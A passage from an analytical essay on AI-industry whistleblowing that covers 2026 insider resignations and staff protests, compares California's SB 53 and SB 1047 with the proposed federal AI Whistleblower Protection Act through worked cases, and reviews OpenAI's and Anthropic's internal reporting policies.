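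Bret Taylor, the new board chair, responded that an outside law firm had reviewed the firing and concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security. Hashim wrote that Taylor "didn't actually rebut anything she said". This seems right, because a board can fire a chief executive for dishonesty without having a particular safety problem in mind. But Taylor's statement counts against the view that the board fired Altman over a dangerous product.

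Hashim covered the hearing in Transformer's next weekly issue, below items on a United Nations report and California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. The item was mainly five short quotations and a link to the written testimony. He called Toner's testimony "particularly good". He included Saunders's allegation about security and Mitchell's call for clarity about "when and how to whistle blow", but not Toner's account of the India launch. His main original reporting that week, with Garrison Lovely, was about the campaign against SB 1047.

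### Resignations and firings in 2026

Several insiders resigned publicly in 2026, including Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon of Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI. It is not clear how much Transformer wrote about these three.

Sharma left partly to write poetry, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, was much blunter. In September he wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. The post got 159 million views, according to Newton's column *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026), in which he disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

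Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had risked equity that had already vested. Coxon's willingness to give up the equity is good evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right.

Axios called him a whistleblower, though "public resignation" probably better describes what he did. He was warning of danger, but he seems to have argued mainly from the speed of AI progress and the race between companies, which outsiders could already see.

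A reply from Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads alignment science there, may have been more informative because he was well placed to know the company's plans. He wrote publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two years earlier, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously. Hubinger's willingness to use his name might mean that it had become safer to speak, or just that Anthropic tolerates more criticism than OpenAI did.

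Public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post. In *AISN #81*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) also credited AI company chief executives who called for a slowdown in the same few days, so it is hard to say how much the resignation contributed.

Transformer reported on other insiders that autumn. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, noted Celia Ford's finding that OpenAI employees were "deeply concerned" about GPT-6 Astra, a new model that was harder to monitor than earlier ones. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, reported that OpenAI had fired three employees, one of whom believed it was "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". This resembles Aschenbrenner's complaint but is weaker evidence of retaliation, because Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI had told him its reason, while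 this employee was stating a belief about the company's motive.

### Political protest by AI workers

AI workers also spoke out about politics. In January 2026, Border Patrol agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old nurse. Hashim collected AI workers' reactions in the Transformer article *AI workers are speaking out about the Minnesota killing*. Jeff Dean, chief scientist at Google DeepMind and Google Research, called the killing "absolutely shameful", and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made similar statements. More than 450 tech workers signed a letter urging their chief executives to speak out and cancel contracts with the immigration agency ICE.

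These people took some professional risk, especially those at OpenAI who discussed the politics of its president, Greg Brockman, a major donor to a pro-Trump fund. But they were not whistleblowers, because they were reacting to a killing that anyone could watch on video and revealed nothing about their employers that outsiders didn't know. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had not commented when Hashim published, but both did later that week. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* linked their comments to "worker outrage", which is plausible, though the executives may have had other reasons.

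The protests at Google that spring are a less clear-cut case. The company agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified work for "any lawful governmental purpose". Celia Ford reported in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* that more than 600 employees had signed a letter against the negotiations, and that some researchers attacked the contract under their own names after Google signed it. The contract stated that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but it gave Google no right to veto the government's decisions. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, according to Fortune (2026).

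Most of this was protest about a contract that the press had already revealed. But one DeepMind researcher also told Ford that senior managers had repeatedly assured staff that Google wouldn't give in to the Pentagon's demands. Outsiders could not have known that, so it was a disclosure as well as a complaint, although breaking an assurance to staff may not legally count as wrongdoing.

Employees who protest can also lose their jobs. Google dropped Project Maven, a military contract involving drone footage, after staff objected in 2018. But in 2024 it fired more than two dozen employees who protested against Project Nimbus, its contract with Israel.

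## Which warnings the law and company policies protect

The law forbids companies to retaliate against insiders only for certain warnings, called protected disclosures. Whether a warning is protected depends on who gives it, what they report and whom they tell. The law also needs a remedy, such as giving fired employees their jobs back, or companies would lose little by ignoring it.

As the "Right to Warn" signatories complained, ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of lawbreaking. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this law protects only reports of violations. A researcher who finds that a new model could help someone make a pathogen may have found nothing illegal. The company may not have to disclose the finding. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous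 incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad US requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm.

Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" even if no law has been broken, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Private-sector employees have to rely on laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. This may be why the whistleblowers who objected to OpenAI's exit agreements took their complaint to the SEC.

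### The federal bill and the two California bills

In May 2025, Senator Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill covering AI company insiders. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier AI companies, that September, before Congress had passed the federal bill. He had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. The table uses the texts of the federal bill, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

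| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | Federal bill (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may speak | Employees, corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| About what | Breaches of the bill's safety duties, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if lawful | Breaches of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of federal law, security lapses that could allow theft of advanced AI, or failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
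| To whom | State Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | State Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, or other covered employees able to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, or colleagues able to act |
| Main remedies | Court orders, damages and fines | Court orders, legal fees and existing state remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

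SB 53 protects warnings about a danger that breaks no law only if the danger is a "catastrophic risk". That means a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that a person directs therefore doesn't count, however large it is.

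SB 53 probably helps employees more by creating new rules that they can report companies for breaking. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking what used to be a voluntary promise is now illegal. Any employee, including those outside the safety teams, can report a violation under California's general whistleblower law. But companies write their own frameworks, and a framework that promises less gives employees less to report. Companies must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

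These duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI identified only OpenAI as publicly known to meet both conditions. More companies have probably met them since then.

SB 1047 covered more people and more kinds of reports than SB 53, but fewer recipients. It forbade retaliation for reports to two state officials, while SB 53 also protects safety staff who warn a manager about a danger that breaks no law.

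### The late changes to SB 53

Early drafts of SB 53 also covered contractors, corporate officers and board members. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists removing contractors among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. San Francisco Public Press traced the narrower coverage to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025. Wiener told the outlet he couldn't recall the details.

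The Signals Network, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, had backed an early draft but called the narrower definition "concerning". Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said companies worried about trade secrets, and that if too many people had protection, more might use it unfairly.

SB 53 can protect reports made before harm occurs. It covers an employee with reasonable cause to believe that a company's activities "pose" a danger, and it defines catastrophic risks as foreseeable ones. The Public Press, whose reporting received a grant from Transformer's publisher, Tarbell, overstated the law's limits when it said that such early reports aren't protected. The outlet seems to have treated the law's list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, as a list of what employees may report. In the whistleblower provisions,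 that list mainly determines which employees qualify for protection.

In Transformer's *OpenAI's descent into slop*, from the week Newsom signed SB 53, Hashim mistakenly wrote that the law protected independent contractors and "other external collaborators". Amendments had removed them from the bill almost a month earlier, so he may have been relying on an old draft. Overall, he thought companies had tried to water the bill down but that it was "still a meaningful step towards good AI governance".

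### Three warnings under the two laws

Suppose an employee sends the board a memo like Aschenbrenner's about weak security. The federal bill closely fits this case because it specifically covers security lapses that could lead to theft. The employee would need to reasonably believe that the person they told could act on the problem. A board member probably qualifies, but the bill refers to someone "working for the employer", and a company might argue that an outside director doesn't work for it.

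SB 53 is less certain to protect the memo. Theft isn't itself a catastrophic risk, so the employee would have to explain how a stolen model could lead to something like a biological attack. It would be easier to show that the company had broken its own framework, which must describe how it secures unreleased model weights. One director also might not count as a person with authority over a researcher. The company's internal reporting channel might be safer, since SB 53 requires large developers to accept anonymous reports from safety staff and share them with directors every quarter.

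Both laws have rules of proof that would help someone in Aschenbrenner's position. He would need to show that the memo probably contributed to his firing, and OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. That would be hard for OpenAI to show if he could prove his account of what the company told him about the memo. Neither law would protect him for the document he later shared with outside researchers.

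SB 53 offers stronger protection to an employee who reports a skipped safety review, like the one alleged for GPT-4 in India. If the company's framework promised a review before release, skipping it would break the law and any employee could report it, but skipping a review that was only an internal custom may be legal. GPT-4 was probably too small to count as a frontier model, so SB 53 might not have covered that launch even if it had been in force.

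The federal bill would often leave this employee unprotected. No federal law requires such a review, and skipping one doesn't show that the model was dangerous. The employee would have to identify a specific danger, or perhaps show that the company had misled consumers about its testing. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recommend extending the bill to breaches of state AI laws, which would fix much of this problem.

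The hardest case is a warning about a lawful but dangerous capability. If a safety researcher tells California's Attorney General that a model could give expert help with a biological weapon, SB 53 protects them. It doesn't protect a contractor who gives the same warning, and it probably doesn't protect a sales employee. The term "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, so the law might not protect someone who volunteered to senators the kind of warning Saunders gave in his testimony.

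The federal bill covers all of these people, names Congress and sets no minimum number of deaths. But it protects reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, not of the danger alone. Gitau and colleagues argue that whistleblowers would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that companies could point to any response as a defence. Someone who reports a danger on the day they find it might be in the weakest position, because the company has not yet had time to respond. The bill's reasonable-belief standard would help, but I still expect lawyers to dispute what "failure to appropriately respond" means.

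Neither law protects someone who goes to the press or posts a warning on X, so the federal bill would not have protected Kokotajlo's public criticism of OpenAI. But the bill does cover former employees. It forbids retaliation through terms that still bind them after they leave, and no contract can waive these rights. Under the bill, OpenAI could not lawfully have cancelled Kokotajlo's equity for reporting a qualifying danger to Congress.

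### What a whistleblower could recover

The federal bill offers double back pay but does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court excluded equity, double back pay for a year would be roughly $480,000 to $620,000, about what the engineer would normally have earned. The engineer could also miss out on any rise in the value of unvested shares.

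California can fine a company up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.002% of the total, so a lawsuit by the employee is probably a much stronger deterrent. One advantage of SB 53 over the federal bill is that a court can order temporary relief while the case continues, which could matter a lot to an employee whose visa depends on the job.

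These remedies don't help people whose reports fall outside the law. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. SB 53 probably would not have covered her concerns, which are far from its definition of a catastrophic risk, unless she was reporting a breach of another law.

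### Where the laws stood in December 2026

SB 53 is in force, but the Attorney General's first annual summary of employees' reports isn't due until 2027, so it is too early to know how many people have used the law. The law also faces some political risk, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the federal Attorney General to challenge state AI laws in court.

The federal bill does not appear to have become law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. It is not clear whether the amendment survived.

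The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, also includes whistleblower protections, according to Sayidali and colleagues, though they consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal. Obernolte was already the lead sponsor of the House version of Grassley's bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025). In Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim called the draft "the best, most serious AI safety bill yet". He praised its independent audits and worried about its three-year block on state laws about AI development, but did not mention whistleblowers.

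If the block on state laws overrode SB 53's safety duties, employees could no longer report breaches of those duties as lawbreaking. The draft's own transparency rules, which Hashim compared to SB 53, might restore some of that protection. He doubted that Congress would pass the draft, and there is no sign that it has.

New York may already be a better place to report a danger that breaks no law. Its general whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees, and protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out* (Clark, 2026) reports that the state began seeking complaints from AI company employees in September 2026.

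A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law. Unlike SB 53, it also protects whistleblowers' relatives, which could matter when both members of a couple work in AI. But it might not protect someone who reports a danger that breaches no EU law. In November 2025, the EU launched a secure tool for reports about AI companies.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's own policies

A company can promise whistleblowers more protection than the law requires. James Ball, who had reported on Edward Snowden's leaked documents for the Guardian, examined AI companies' promises in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a mix of original reporting and opinion that Transformer published in December 2025. Hashim does not seem to have published his own view of these policies or of Grassley's bill.

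OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements. Ball found it too general, with few specific guarantees for people who use it. OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and those it dismisses could lose valuable future payouts. Probably his strongest criticism is that reports went through the company's legal team, because an employee who later sued could have already given evidence to the lawyers defending OpenAI.

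Ball also reported that Anthropic was about to publish a whistleblowing policy, and it did within days. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that helps insiders find legal and financial support, had been campaigning for companies to publish their policies. Its *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credited Ball with the news. Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had not published complete policies.

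Anthropic's reporting policy covered only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more powerful models. Separate, unpublished policies dealt with other misconduct. Employees and board members, and apparently outside research partners, could report anonymously through a third-party service. Reports went to Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they were about Kaplan. The reporting policy would cover a warning about a skipped review if the scaling policy required that review, but it might not cover a warning about a danger the scaling policy failed to anticipate.

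Anthropic also promised to monitor how well the system worked, though it was unclear whether it would publish the results. These would be useful because internal reporting can be risky. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, compared with 95% of those who suffered retaliation. If the two groups were comparable, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who didn't. The groups probably aren't comparable, and a company can't easily punish someone it doesn't know about, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

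AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Ball that one AI company had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it, which makes the claim hard to check. Koch also co-wrote both analyses of the federal bill discussed above and a commentary on SB 53. Much of the detailed criticism of these laws therefore comes from a small group of advocates, though the texts of the laws support most of it.

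Companies' main objection is that whistleblower protections could expose trade secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have used this argument in lobbying against such laws, according to The Information, although Anthropic supported SB 53. The objection is reasonable for disclosures to the press, but much weaker for the reports these laws protect, which go to managers and officials. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests and requires the Attorney General to consider trade secrets before passing the reports on.

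The Information reported in 2026 that OpenAI had updated its policy, under a headline that said OpenAI had one-upped Anthropic. It is not clear what OpenAI changed, or whether reports still go through its legal team.
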